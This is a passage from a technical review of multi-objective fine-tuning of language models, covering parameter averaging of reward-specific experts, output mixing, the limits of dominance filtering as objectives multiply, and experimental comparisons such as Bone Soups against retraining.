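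The proof assumes that each expert has reached the best possible score on its objective, but *Merge and Guide* observes that an expert trained on a single reward is not always the best policy for that reward. The proof also assumes that the parameters contribute to the reward separately, or would after a suitable change of coordinates. The quadratic form is an approximation that is reasonable when the experts remain close together. Rame and colleagues expect strongly opposed rewards to push the experts further apart, which would make the approximation worse, and to raise M, which would loosen the bound.

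One proposal is to use a different coefficient for each parameter, based on the Fisher information, which estimates how much the outputs depend on that parameter. In the example, this would allow the merged policy to reach the optimum. However, the Fisher information is difficult to estimate for billions of parameters.

### What the first hypothesis guarantees as experts are added

The first hypothesis applies to any number of experts, but its guarantee can weaken as the number grows. The following calculation is not from Rame and colleagues. It applies their inequality to invented scores. Suppose each expert gains 10 points over the starting model on its own objective and loses 1 point on every other objective. With N experts in equal proportions, the guaranteed gain on each objective is

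(10 − (N − 1)) / N = 11/N − 1

This is 4.5 points for two experts, 1.2 for five, 0.1 for ten and zero for eleven. At twelve it is slightly negative, so the inequality would permit a merged policy that was worse than the starting model on every objective.

Even with unequal coefficients, at most ten objectives can have a positive guaranteed gain at once. An objective whose expert has coefficient λ has a guaranteed gain of 11λ − 1, which is positive only if λ is above 1/11, and the coefficients add up to 1. If the experts improved each other's objectives instead of worsening them, the guarantee would remain positive for any number of objectives.

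These figures bound what is guaranteed and do not predict the actual result. The inequality uses only the experts' scores, not the score of the model they started from. If the rewards are quadratic and equally steep in every direction, the same gains and losses determine how far the experts are from each other and from the starting model, and an equally weighted average of the experts gains 4.5 + 5.5/N points on every objective.

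| Experts averaged equally | Gain guaranteed by the hypothesis | Gain with equally steep quadratic rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.25 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| 12 | −0.08 | 4.96 |

In this favourable case, twelve experts still combine into a policy much better than the starting model, but in an unfavourable one the hypothesis could be false and the result could fall below the guarantee. According to *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025), experts that differ greatly may merge into a policy that performs poorly on all objectives.

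### Deriving output mixing

Output mixing has a firmer foundation in the exact solution for KL-penalised training. For a weighted sum of rewards, that solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ w_i r_i(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Each expert π_i already contains the information about its own reward r_i. By the same solution, exp(r_i/β) equals π_i/π_ref up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this for every reward gives

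π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · Π (π_i(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))^w_i = Π π_i(y | x)^w_i

Shi and colleagues prove that a developer can get the best policy for any weights by raising each expert's probability for a reply to the power of that expert's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling the products to add up to 1 across all replies. The reference policy cancels out because the weights add up to 1. The paper also extends the result to several other penalties.

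Suppose there are three possible replies. The helpfulness expert gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the harmlessness expert gives them 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. Choosing an expert by coin toss produces the middle reply 25% of the time. With equal weights, the product rule produces the middle reply 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. Multiplication favours replies that are reasonably likely under both experts, because a very low probability from either one makes the product small.

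The combined policy is the true optimum for the weighted sum, so it has the strengths and weaknesses of weighted sums, including their dependence on the units of the rewards.

The experts must also share a reference policy and a value of β. If one expert trained with β = 0.1 and another with β = 0.2, equal exponents give the best policy for weights of 2/3 and 1/3, because the weaker penalty let the first expert move further from the reference policy for each point of reward. A developer who knows both values can correct for this.

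*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) extends the formula to exponents that do not add up to 1. The reference policy then stays in the product, with an exponent of 1 minus their sum. The method can also estimate exponents for a new reward by scoring a small sample of replies and fitting the scores to the experts' log-ratios, log(π_i/π_ref). A good fit on held-out replies suggests that the experts can represent the new objective, while a poor fit suggests that the developer needs to train another expert.

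Even an imperfectly trained expert is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β times its log-ratio. The product of the experts is therefore always the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards they have in effect learned, which may differ from the rewards the developer intended.

### Why the penalty is necessary

Experts trained without a penalty can lose the information needed to find a compromise. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four replies scored on two objectives. The first reply scores 1 and −1, and the second scores −1 and 1. One of the remaining two scores 0.5 on both objectives, and the other scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, each expert always gives the reply that scores highest on its own objective, so one gives only the first reply and the other only the second. With equal weights, the best choice is the reply that scores 0.5 on both objectives. But the experts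 would be identical whichever of the last two replies that was, so no method that uses only the experts can find it reliably.

A KL penalty prevents this because the optimal expert gives some probability to every reply the reference policy could produce, and the rewards can be worked out from those probabilities. Shi and colleagues prove that some other penalties, including total variation and chi-squared, do not prevent it. For these penalties, they can construct cases in which any method of combining experts falls short of the best policy by as much as they like.

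### Whole replies and single tokens

The product rule gives probabilities for complete replies. Rescaling them exactly would require adding up the products for every possible reply, which is impossible in practice. Developers instead multiply the experts' probabilities for the next token, rescale over the vocabulary, choose a token and repeat. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that this procedure does not generally give the same distribution over replies as the product rule.

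The exact rule and the token-by-token rule can give the same reply different probabilities. For example, suppose two experts both begin a reply with X half the time and Y half the time. After Y, both always continue in the same way. After X, one expert chooses ending *a* 90% of the time and ending *b* 10%, while the other does the reverse. Under the exact rule with equal weights, the products are 0.15 for Xa, 0.15 for Xb and 0.5 for the reply starting with Y. Rescaling gives Y a probability of 62.5%. Under the token-by-token rule, Y has a probability of only 50%, because the experts agree about the first token.

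The exact optimum gives less probability to openings that lead to disagreement later, but a token-by-token decoder chooses the opening without accounting for that disagreement. If each expert gave its preferred ending 99% probability and the other ending 1%, the exact probability of Y would rise to about 83%, while the token-by-token approximation would stay at 50%. The two rules agree when the rescaling factors do not depend on the preceding tokens, but there is no reason to expect this in general.

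Shi and colleagues also prove that the reply with the largest product is the most probable under the reference policy among all replies whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold. In practice they search for it greedily, one token at a time, and they acknowledge that this token-level search may lower performance.

### An optimum that no average reaches

Shi and colleagues use the exact optimum to test the hypothesis behind parameter averaging. Their Theorem 2 shows that for some networks, rewards and weights, no average of the experts' parameters gives the best policy. For the KL penalty, they prove this with an example of three replies and three experts. Reward i is 1 for reply i and 0 for the others, the reference policy gives all replies equal probability, and β is 1.

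The network produces a logit for each reply by multiplying the number in that reply's position in one layer by the number in the same position in the next. The probability of a reply is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Expert i has a 1 in position i of each layer and zeros elsewhere, so reply i has a logit of 1 × 1 = 1 and the others have logits of 0. Averaging the experts with weights λ_i puts λ_i in position i of both layers, so the logit for reply i becomes λ_i².

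Suppose a user wants weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The optimal logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, plus any constant shared by all three. To reach them, an average would need coefficients of at least 0, 0.58 and 0.82, the square roots of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. These add up to 1.39, but the coefficients must add up to 1, so no average reaches the optimum. Output mixing reaches it exactly because it averages the logits directly.

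The loss in this example is modest. Using the user's weights as coefficients achieves about 87% of the possible improvement over the reference policy in penalised weighted reward, and the best coefficients achieve about 88%. The example is little guide to the size of the loss in practice.

The averaged policy is not dominated either. With coefficients of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, it is the exact optimum for weights of about 0.15, 0.26 and 0.59, and every other average in this example is also optimal for some weights. However, users cannot reach part of the front and do not get the trade-off they requested. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the same theorem under the heading that such baselines are "not Pareto-optimal". For this example, that is true only in the sense that the averages do not cover the whole front. In the two-parameter example with quadratic rewards,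 averages can be dominated.

Averaging is perfect for some networks. If the experts differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters averages their logits, which is identical to output mixing. Fine-tuned language models fall somewhere between this case and the counterexample, and an existence proof cannot determine where. Shi and colleagues describe earlier merging results as competitive. They conclude that merging lacks a guarantee, and add that even when a suitable average exists, the right coefficients may depend on the user's weights in a complicated way.

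### Imperfect experts

Real training does not reach the exact optimum, so Shi and colleagues bound the effect of errors on output mixing. Let L be the largest error in the log-probability that any expert gives to any reply, compared with the ideal expert for the same reward. Let C be an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy to each real and each ideal expert. The mixed policy then falls short of the optimum by at most

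2 · exp(C) · L

in units of reward divided by β. The bound has no explicit term for the number of experts. Because the weights add up to 1, the errors are averaged, not added. But C and L must hold for every expert, so adding one badly trained expert can raise both.

The factor exp(C) can be large. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two possible replies half the time, and their rewards differ by 10. With β = 1, exp(C) is at least 74. Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice because developers limit how far training moves a policy.

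The factor is unnecessary under their own assumptions. Before rescaling, the mixture's error in the log-probability of any reply is a weighted average of the experts' errors, so it is at most L. Rescaling shifts every log-probability by the same amount, which is also at most L. The total shortfall is therefore at most 2L, however far the experts have moved from the reference policy.

The main remaining difficulty is L, because it is the worst error over all possible replies, including those the experts almost never produce. Errors also accumulate along a reply. An error of 0.01 in the log-probability of each token, always in the same direction, adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. With β = 0.1, the tighter bound would then allow a loss of 0.4 points of reward. Both bounds apply to the exact distribution over whole replies, so they don't account for any further loss from mixing token by token.

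### Recent theory on when averaging works

*Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) describes theoretical results on merging fully trained networks as limited. According to *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), most existing theory covers either checkpoints from one training run or models trained on the same data, and merging models trained on different tasks is the least understood case. Combining experts trained on different rewards is closest to that case.

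Their own analysis splits the error of a merged model into two parts. Optimisation error is how far the model falls short of the best possible fit to the training data. Generalisation error is how much worse it does on new data than on the training data. Longer fine-tuning reduces optimisation error, but their upper bound on generalisation error grows in proportion to the number of training steps and to the square of the learning rate. The merged model should therefore improve at first and then get worse as its experts train longer. Theory borrowed from federated learning, in which separate computers train copies of a model and regularly average them, had predicted steady improvement.

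Li and colleagues tested these predictions with thousands of fine-tuned models on 20 image-classification tasks. Their work suggests that, for developers who merge policies, the expert that performs best on its own may not be the best one to merge. Rame and colleagues had found that averaging still worked after they doubled the training time on two tasks, but that is consistent with a decline that begins later.

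The analysis assumes that the loss is smooth, that the noise in training is bounded and that the tasks differ by a bounded amount. It concerns the average loss over all tasks. A merged model could have a low average loss and still do badly on one task, so the bound cannot establish that a policy is on the Pareto front. Li and colleagues prove that discarding some of the experts' parameter changes before merging, as the methods TIES and DARE do, lowers the bound, but this does not ensure that the actual error falls.

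*Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space* (2026) treats merging as an estimation problem in which each expert is evidence about where the merged parameters should be. Equal averaging and Fisher-weighted averaging are special cases that assume a large departure from any expert is extremely improbable, so a single outlying expert can shift the result a long way. The paper instead assumes that large departures are less improbable, and proves that its algorithm for finding the merged parameters converges. This may help when an outlying expert is just a bad one. But when each expert represents a different objective, the outlier may be the only expert trained on its objective, and a merge that discounts it will tend to underweight that objective.

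## Calculations on dominance filtering as objectives multiply

A developer who retrains for eleven weightings, or averages two experts in eleven proportions, must choose among eleven candidate policies. Dominance filtering shortens the list without requiring any weights. If every criterion people care about has a reward, nobody has a reason to prefer a discarded candidate, however many objectives there are. But the filter tends to remove fewer candidates with each extra objective, and with ten it may remove almost none.

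### The chance that one candidate dominates another

If two candidates have random, independent scores on K objectives, with no ties, the first beats the second on any given objective with probability 1/2 and on all of them with probability 1/2^K. The second is equally likely to beat the first on all of them, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × 1/2^K, or 1/2^(K−1). Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) derive this probability in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, and it falls from 1/2 for two objectives to 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten.

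Measurement error also makes dominance harder to detect as objectives multiply. Suppose one candidate is better than another on every objective, and each noisy comparison gets the order right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The filter then detects the dominance 81% of the time with two objectives, but only 35% of the time with ten.

### How many candidates survive

In a larger pool, each candidate has more rivals that might dominate it. Let E(n, K) be the expected number of undominated candidates among n, still with independent scores. With one objective only the best candidate survives, so E(n, 1) = 1. For more objectives,

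E(n, K) = Σ E(j, K − 1)/j, summed over j = 1, …, n

This follows from sorting the candidates from best to worst on the last objective. Only the candidates ahead of the one in place j can dominate it, and they already beat it on that objective. It therefore survives exactly when none of them dominates it on the remaining K − 1 objectives. The first j candidates are equally likely to be undominated within that group on those objectives, so the probability is E(j, K − 1)/j. Summing these probabilities over all n places gives the total. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, use an equivalent recursion for the probability that a single candidate survives. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) relates the same sum to candidates that arrive one at a time, with arrival order replacing the last objective.

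For two objectives and 100 candidates, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Applying the recursion again gives 14.3 for three objectives.

| Objectives | Chance that one of two candidates dominates the other | Expected survivors among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 43.9 |
| 7 | 1/64 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 93.8 |

Mathematicians often quote the approximation (ln n)^(K−1)/(K−1)!, which is correct in the limit of a very large pool with K fixed but badly wrong for pools of this size. For 100 candidates and ten objectives, it predicts fewer than three survivors.

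Producing more candidates makes the filter more selective, but slowly. Jacobovic and Zuk prove that, as the number of candidates n grows, a candidate's chance of surviving the filter tends to zero if the number of objectives grows more slowly than ln n, and to one if it grows faster. To keep the filter about as selective as before, a developer therefore needs roughly 2.7 times as many candidates for each extra objective. A pool of 100 candidates for five objectives would need to grow to about 15,000 for ten.

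Above a certain number of objectives, the filter typically removes nothing. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) puts this threshold at about 2.885 · ln n objectives for n candidates, which is 13.3 for 100 candidates. With K objectives, the expected number of pairs in which one candidate dominates the other is n(n − 1)/2^K. For 100 candidates, this is 9.7 with ten objectives, 0.6 with fourteen and less than 0.01 with twenty.

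### Simulations with up to twenty objectives

Allmendinger and colleagues checked the effect on NK-landscapes, artificial problems in which each candidate is a string of zeros and ones. Each position in the string makes a random contribution between 0 and 1 to each objective, and the score on an objective is the average of those contributions. The problem becomes more rugged as more positions influence each other's contributions, but the simulations used the smoothest setting, with no such influence. The strings had ten positions, which gives 1,024 candidates, and the researchers generated 30 random problems while varying the number of objectives from 2 to 20.

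With two objectives, fewer than 5% of the candidates were Pareto optimal. The share rose to about 50% with seven objectives and to more than 99% with twenty. For 1,024 independent candidates, the recursion gives 0.7% with two objectives, 40% with seven and 99.9% with twenty. We should expect some discrepancy because the simulated candidates include every possible string and so are not independent draws.

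The agreement is closer for small random samples. Among ten candidates, about 30% were undominated with two objectives and 50% with three, compared with 29% and 51% from the recursion. With six objectives the share was above 90%, and with twelve or more it stayed above 90% for every sample size the researchers tried.

In the simulations, undominated strings resembled one another much more than random strings did when there were few objectives. With more than 13 objectives, they differed from one another in about as many positions as random strings did, and being undominated hardly set a string apart. Corne and Knowles (2007), in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, explain that, as a result, search algorithms that choose the next generation of candidates by dominance come close to choosing at random.

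### Counting conflicts instead of names

Real objectives are rarely independent. Dominance is more common when two rewards tend to rise together and rarer when one tends to fall as the other rises. For two normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, the chance that one of two candidates dominates the other is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is two thirds when ρ is 0.5 and one third when ρ is −0.5.

The number of rewards can therefore be a misleading guide to how often one candidate dominates another. Suppose five of ten reward models rank every candidate by one standard and the other five by a second, independent standard. The chance of dominance is then one half, as for two independent objectives, rather than one in 512, as for ten. But a single pair of exactly opposed objectives is enough to disable the filter. If one reward always rises with the length of a reply and another always falls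 with it, no reply dominates another of a different length, however many other objectives favour it.

Zero correlation between two objectives doesn't determine how many points are undominated. *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018) compares random points in a square with random points in a disc. The two coordinates are uncorrelated in both shapes, but the number of undominated points grows like ln n in the square and like √n in the disc. The disc has more because its undominated points lie near a curved edge, where a gain in one coordinate means a loss in the other. For 10,000 points, ln n is about 9 and √n is 100.

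Trained policies may be closer to the disc case than to the independent model. Competent training moves candidates towards a front, where they differ mainly in how they trade one objective against another, so more of them will survive filtering than the independent model predicts. Filtering should remove more candidates from a pool that includes early checkpoints, saved before training had improved them much.

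A developer can look for redundant objectives by removing one and checking whether the dominance relations change. Corne and Knowles describe this approach and a simpler one that drops objectives highly correlated with others. Either method can make the dominance filter useful again. But two rewards that agree on 95% of replies may disagree on the replies that the developer added the second reward to handle.

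### The growing number of weightings

As objectives multiply, a weighted sum can still choose between policies, since almost any set of weights gives one policy the highest score. But the number of weightings to try grows quickly. If weights move in steps of 1/H (H is 10 for steps of one tenth), there are C(H + K − 1, K − 1) weightings for K objectives, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

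| Objectives | Weight settings | Settings with no zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1 |

The last column matters because the guarantee against dominated policies requires every weight to be positive. With ten objectives, only one setting on this grid meets that requirement, and it gives each objective a weight of one tenth. With eleven objectives, every setting gives at least one objective a weight of zero.

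The same counts apply when a developer chooses the proportions for merging experts. Averaging parameters takes little compute, but someone still has to evaluate each merged model.

A smaller set of weightings leaves wide gaps between them. Allmendinger and colleagues spread at least 100 weightings evenly over all the possibilities and found that the average distance between random pairs rose from about 0.5 for two objectives to nearly 1 for fourteen or more. With more than twelve objectives, even the average distance between a weighting and the nearest tenth of the others exceeded 0.5. Kim and colleagues observed that one policy often works well for neighbouring weightings, but this is less useful when no weighting in the set has a near neighbour.

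### The cost of hypervolume

Comparing whole fronts also gets harder with more objectives. Hypervolume, one measure used for this, is the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, down to a chosen reference point. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the best general algorithm for computing it exactly takes time that grows as N^(K/3) for N policies and K objectives, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 policies this is 10^K, so each extra objective multiplies the computing time by about ten.

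The alternative to exact computation is to scatter random points in a box and calculate the share that some policy dominates. In tests with 1,000 policies, this was slower than exact computation for four objectives, about as fast for six, and clearly faster for eight and ten. But an estimate five times as precise needs about 25 times as many points, and at that precision sampling would have been faster only for ten objectives.

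The choice of reference point still matters when the hypervolume can be computed faster. The earlier policies A, B and C score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). With a reference point of (0, 0), their hypervolume is 16 and all of it comes from B, because A and C each score zero on one objective and so dominate a region with no area. With a reference point of (−10, −10), the hypervolume is 316. Removing B now lowers it by 16, while removing A or C lowers it by 60, so the balanced policy B goes from being the only one that contributes to the one that contributes least.

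### Ways to discard more candidates

Researchers in evolutionary optimisation, which improves a population of candidates by repeated selection and variation, found long before language models that dominance rules out few candidates when there are many objectives. Wu, Li and colleagues (2017) list many remedies in *Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Based on Adversarial Decomposition*. These remedies leave fewer candidates, but each requires a judgement about trade-offs that dominance avoids.

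A tolerance margin, or ε-dominance, is the simplest way to filter out more candidates. It adds a small amount ε to every score of one candidate, then checks whether that candidate is at least as good as another on every objective. If the first candidate is better by 5 points on nine objectives and worse by 0.1 on the tenth, ordinary dominance keeps both, while a margin of 0.2 removes the second. That seems sensible unless the tenth objective measures how often the policy leaks private data. The developer has decided to ignore losses of up to 0.2 points on any objective, but how much that matters depends on the units of each reward. Small losses also add up when a developer filters repeatedly during training. If each new winner is 0.1 points worse on the tenth objective, fifty rounds lose 5 points.

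Rounding has a similar effect. Jacobovic and Zuk show that if every score is a pass or a fail with equal probability, most candidates start to survive at 2.885 · ln n objectives instead of ln n. (They use a strict definition under which candidates with identical scores eliminate each other.) For 100 candidates, this is about 13 objectives instead of 5. The drawbacks are that a candidate just above the pass mark counts as equal to an excellent one, and that somebody has to choose the mark.

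Reference points require more machinery. Antkiewicz and Myszkowski (2024), in *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)*, set out the steps in one widely used method, U-NSGA-III:

1. Sort the candidates into layers. The first contains the undominated candidates, the second contains those that become undominated once the first is gone, and so on.
2. Accept whole layers until the next one would exceed the number of places.
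3. Rescale the objectives, and assign each candidate to the nearest of several lines that run from the origin through the reference points.
4. Fill the remaining places from the lines with the fewest candidates, taking the candidate closest to the line if there are several.

With two objectives, the first two steps make much of the selection, but with ten, the first layer may already be too large to keep in full. The reference points then determine the entire selection, so whoever placed them has decided which trade-offs are represented.

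A related method, θ-DEA, gives each candidate a penalty of d₁ + θ · d₂, where d₁ is the distance to the ideal point along the reference line and d₂ is the distance from the line. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scoring can rank a dominated candidate above one that dominates it. Suppose the ideal point is (10, 10), the line represents equal shortfalls on both objectives, and θ is 5, the value Wu and colleagues use. A candidate scoring (6, 6) lies on the line and has a penalty of 5.7. A candidate scoring (6, 8) dominates it, but has a penalty of 11.3 because it is off the line.

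Corne and Knowles compare ways of ranking undominated candidates without explicit priorities among the objectives. In their example, three candidates score (1, 3, 6), (2, 2, 9) and (5, 4, 5), where lower scores are better, and none dominates another. Average ranking ranks the candidates on each objective and adds up each candidate's ranks. The totals are 5, 6 and 7, so the first candidate wins. In tests with 5 to 20 objectives, simple variants of this method usually did best.

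Adding up places without weights counts every objective equally. If the developer had measured the third criterion with four nearly identical rewards instead of one, the totals would be 11, 15 and 10, and the third candidate would win. Duplicating a reward never changes which candidates dominate others, but it can change the winner under average ranking. With only two objectives, the undominated candidates appear in opposite orders on the two lists, so if there are no ties, they all have the same total and the method cannot separate them.

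Under the favour relation, one candidate beats another if it is better on more objectives, regardless of how much better. The results can form a cycle. Corne and Knowles give an example with four candidates and six objectives in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, the third beats the fourth, and the fourth beats the first. The usual fix is to treat all the candidates in the cycle as tied, which may leave no ranking at all.

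A third method, k-optimality, measures how many objectives one can ignore before a candidate becomes dominated. In the example with three candidates, only the first remains undominated on every pair of objectives. The method favours all-rounders over specialists, which is a reasonable but subjective preference. Checking every subset also becomes impractical with more than about twenty objectives.

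### Dominance filtering in training

Some recent methods apply dominance to finished models, and others to the data or replies used in training. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) addresses how to choose among language models when people compare them in pairs on separate objectives. Its method selects which comparisons to collect next to identify the undominated models rather than a single overall winner. This can reduce the number of comparisons needed, but if most of the models are undominated, the correct result is still a long list.

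In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) score every prompt and reply in a dataset with one reward model per objective and keep the undominated examples. These are too few to train on, so they add the examples that are undominated among the rest, and repeat this until they have enough. For each user preference, they fine-tune a model on the examples closest to a chosen direction in the space of rewards. Some of these models then generate new replies, which go through the same filter and provide data for a second round of fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues report better results than five other methods on two tasks.

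The filter compares examples across the whole dataset, so a reply to an easy prompt can eliminate a good reply to a hard one. This comparison wouldn't arise when choosing between replies to the same prompt. The method could therefore discard hard prompts whose best available replies score only modestly.

The direction causes a separate difficulty when there are many objectives. It starts from the best score on every objective and, once all the rewards have the same range, allows a shortfall on each in proportion to 1 minus its weight. With two objectives weighted 0.75 and 0.25, the more important one gets a third of the other's shortfall. With ten objectives, one weighted 0.25 and the other nine 0.083 each, the ratio of the weights is again three to one. But the shortfalls are in proportion to 0.75 and 0.917, so the favoured objective's shortfall is only 18% smaller than each of the others.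 A user with strong priorities would get nearly the same training data as one with none.

Other methods learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt. *SPA* (2025) trains on pairs in which one reply is better on both harmlessness and helpfulness, and it ranks the two objectives in a strict order of priority. It therefore needs no weights where the objectives agree, and it follows the order of priority where they conflict.

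*GPDPO* (2026) reports how often such pairs occurred in an experiment that trained Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with one reward for correctness and another for length. The researchers sampled four replies to each prompt and used a filter to set aside replies on which the rewards conflicted. They counted the usable pairs that included at least one of these replies. Over 200 training steps with a related method, GD²PO, they found 52,421 pairs in which one reply dominated the other, but only 6,374 in which it was strictly better on both rewards.

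The remaining 88% tied on one reward, so the other reward alone decided which reply was better. Ties make dominance much more common than the formula for continuous scores implies, but a pair that ties on correctness contains no information about how to trade correctness against length.

Pairs in which one reply dominates the other could quickly become rare as rewards are added. Four replies form six pairs. If scores are independent and never tie, an average of three of those pairs would show dominance under two objectives, but only 6/512 would under ten, so at most one group in 85 would contain any dominance. This would be a serious problem for GRPO-Pareto, a baseline in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026). The paper trains models to write code, checks their answers with several tests, and compares its own method with this baseline. GRPO-Pareto samples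 a group of answers to each problem and adjusts the model according to which answers dominate others in the group. If none does, every answer gets a coefficient of zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

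## Experiments comparing merged, retrained and steerable policies

With two or three objectives, researchers can plot each method's whole Pareto front and see whether one method's policies dominate another's. They usually generate replies to held-out prompts under eleven weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), score the replies with reward models and plot the average scores. Retraining for each weighting is the natural baseline because it optimises each weighted sum directly. Merged and steerable policies are attractive if they come close to the results of retraining with much less training.

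### Averaging against retraining

Rame and colleagues compared merged and retrained policies in 2023 using LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained two experts to summarise news reports and two to summarise Reddit posts. In each pair, one expert's reward model favoured completeness and the other's favoured factual accuracy. They trained the experts with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and updated only small added matrices called low-rank adapters. They then averaged the parameters of each pair in varying proportions, and separately retrained the model on several weightings of the same rewards.

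Hypervolume here is the area between a front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news summaries, retraining scored 0.340 and averaging 0.367, making retraining about 7% better. On Reddit summaries, averaging scored 1.176 and retraining 1.186, a difference of less than 1%. On image captioning, with two measures of word overlap with human captions as the objectives, both methods scored 0.140.

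On image generation with a 2.2-billion-parameter model, averaging reached a better front than retraining. The objectives were two reward models of visual taste, called ava and cafe. Mixing 10% or 20% of the cafe expert into the ava expert even raised the ava score, so the ava expert cannot have been the best available policy for its own reward. Retraining must also have failed to maximise its weighted sums, since no merged policy could dominate a policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights.

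In a locomotion experiment, where a simulated humanoid learned to walk, retraining slightly beat the front that averaging the experts produced. Each expert's reward was the humanoid's speed minus α times the sum of its squared actions, with α = 0 for a risky expert and α = 1 for a cautious one. The retrained policy used α = 0.5. Another experiment, on finding described objects in pictures, used separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Averaging the three experts equally only recovered the starting model's performance, and retraining on the combined rewards did about the same.

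The tests on answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant were easier to pass. Rame and colleagues retrained only one policy per task, with equal weights. The two reward models for each task both scored whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Such rewards conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do, so good results on these tasks are weak evidence that averaging works under strong conflict.

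### Output mixing against averaging

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested output mixing, which is exact in theory for whole replies. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on conversations with an assistant, then used PPO to train separate experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Mixing beat parameter averaging on all three pairs of objectives, but retraining did better than mixing on the pair of harmlessness and humour. On Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, the Pareto front for mixing generally lay above those for averaging and retraining.

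With equal weights on all three assistant objectives, mixing achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than averaging did. That percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Human comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 1 to every reward would fit the data equally well. If the averages were 1.128 and 1, for instance, this shift would reduce the advantage from 12.8% to 6.4% for the same replies.

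Shi and colleagues also trained experts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. They started from Alpaca-7B and used two sets of comparisons, one of which reply was better and one of which was safer. Mixing again generally beat averaging, but a retraining method designed for DPO did slightly better than mixing.

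A later comparison by another group, in *Bone Soups* (2025), found a much smaller advantage for mixing. It ran both methods with LLaMA-2-7B and measured hypervolume so that larger was better. Mixing scored 1.08 against 1.06 for averaging on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 0.62 against 0.61 on Reddit summaries. Averaging did better on helpfulness and humour, scoring 1.12 against 1.09. *Bone Soups* proposes a rival to both methods, so it has no obvious reason to favour averaging over mixing. On this evidence, mixing has little practical advantage over averaging despite its exact theory, and it has to run every expert for every token.

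### Experts trained on mixed rewards

Bone Soups trains each expert with a weight of β on its main objective and divides the remaining 1 − β equally among the other objectives. With two objectives and β = 0.7, one expert trains on a 70/30 mixture and the other on a 30/70 mixture.

The developer then has to work out how much of each expert a given user needs. The method chooses coefficients that reproduce the user's weights when applied to the experts' training mixtures. If λ is the coefficient for the 70/30 expert, a user who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the solution of

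0.7λ + 0.3(1 − λ) = 0.6

which is λ = 0.75. In general, the experts' training weights form the columns of a matrix B, the user's weights form a vector μ, and the coefficients are B⁻¹μ. Plain averaging is the special case in which each expert trains on a single reward and B is the identity matrix.

The choice of β and the amount of extrapolation both depend on the data. The developer tries β = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the normal training and keeps the value with the best hypervolume. After merging, the developer extrapolates by moving the parameters 10% to 50% further from the starting model, and picks the percentage that does best on validation data.

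*Bone Soups* reports these hypervolumes, where larger is better:

| Objectives | Averaging | Output mixing | Rewards-in-Context | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and quality of summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |

Rewards-in-Context, which did best on summaries, is a single model trained to imitate replies labelled with their reward scores. At run time, the prompt states the scores the user wants. On summaries, however, it followed the requested weights less reliably than the Bone Soups method. *Bone Soups* measures this by comparing pairs of policies and counting how often their scores on both objectives fall in the same order as the requested weights. On this task, the Bone Soups method got the order right for every pair, compared with 82% of pairs for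 Rewards-in-Context.

The paper also tests question answering with T5-large, a smaller model, on each pair of three rewards. For factuality and relevance, the hypervolume was 0.35 with Bone Soups, 0.28 with averaging and 0.27 with retraining. In the same order, the hypervolumes were 0.86, 0.82 and 0.61 for completeness and relevance, and 0.20, 0.17 and 0.16 for factuality and completeness. In a three-objective test, reported only as a plot, the Bone Soups front dominated the retrained one.

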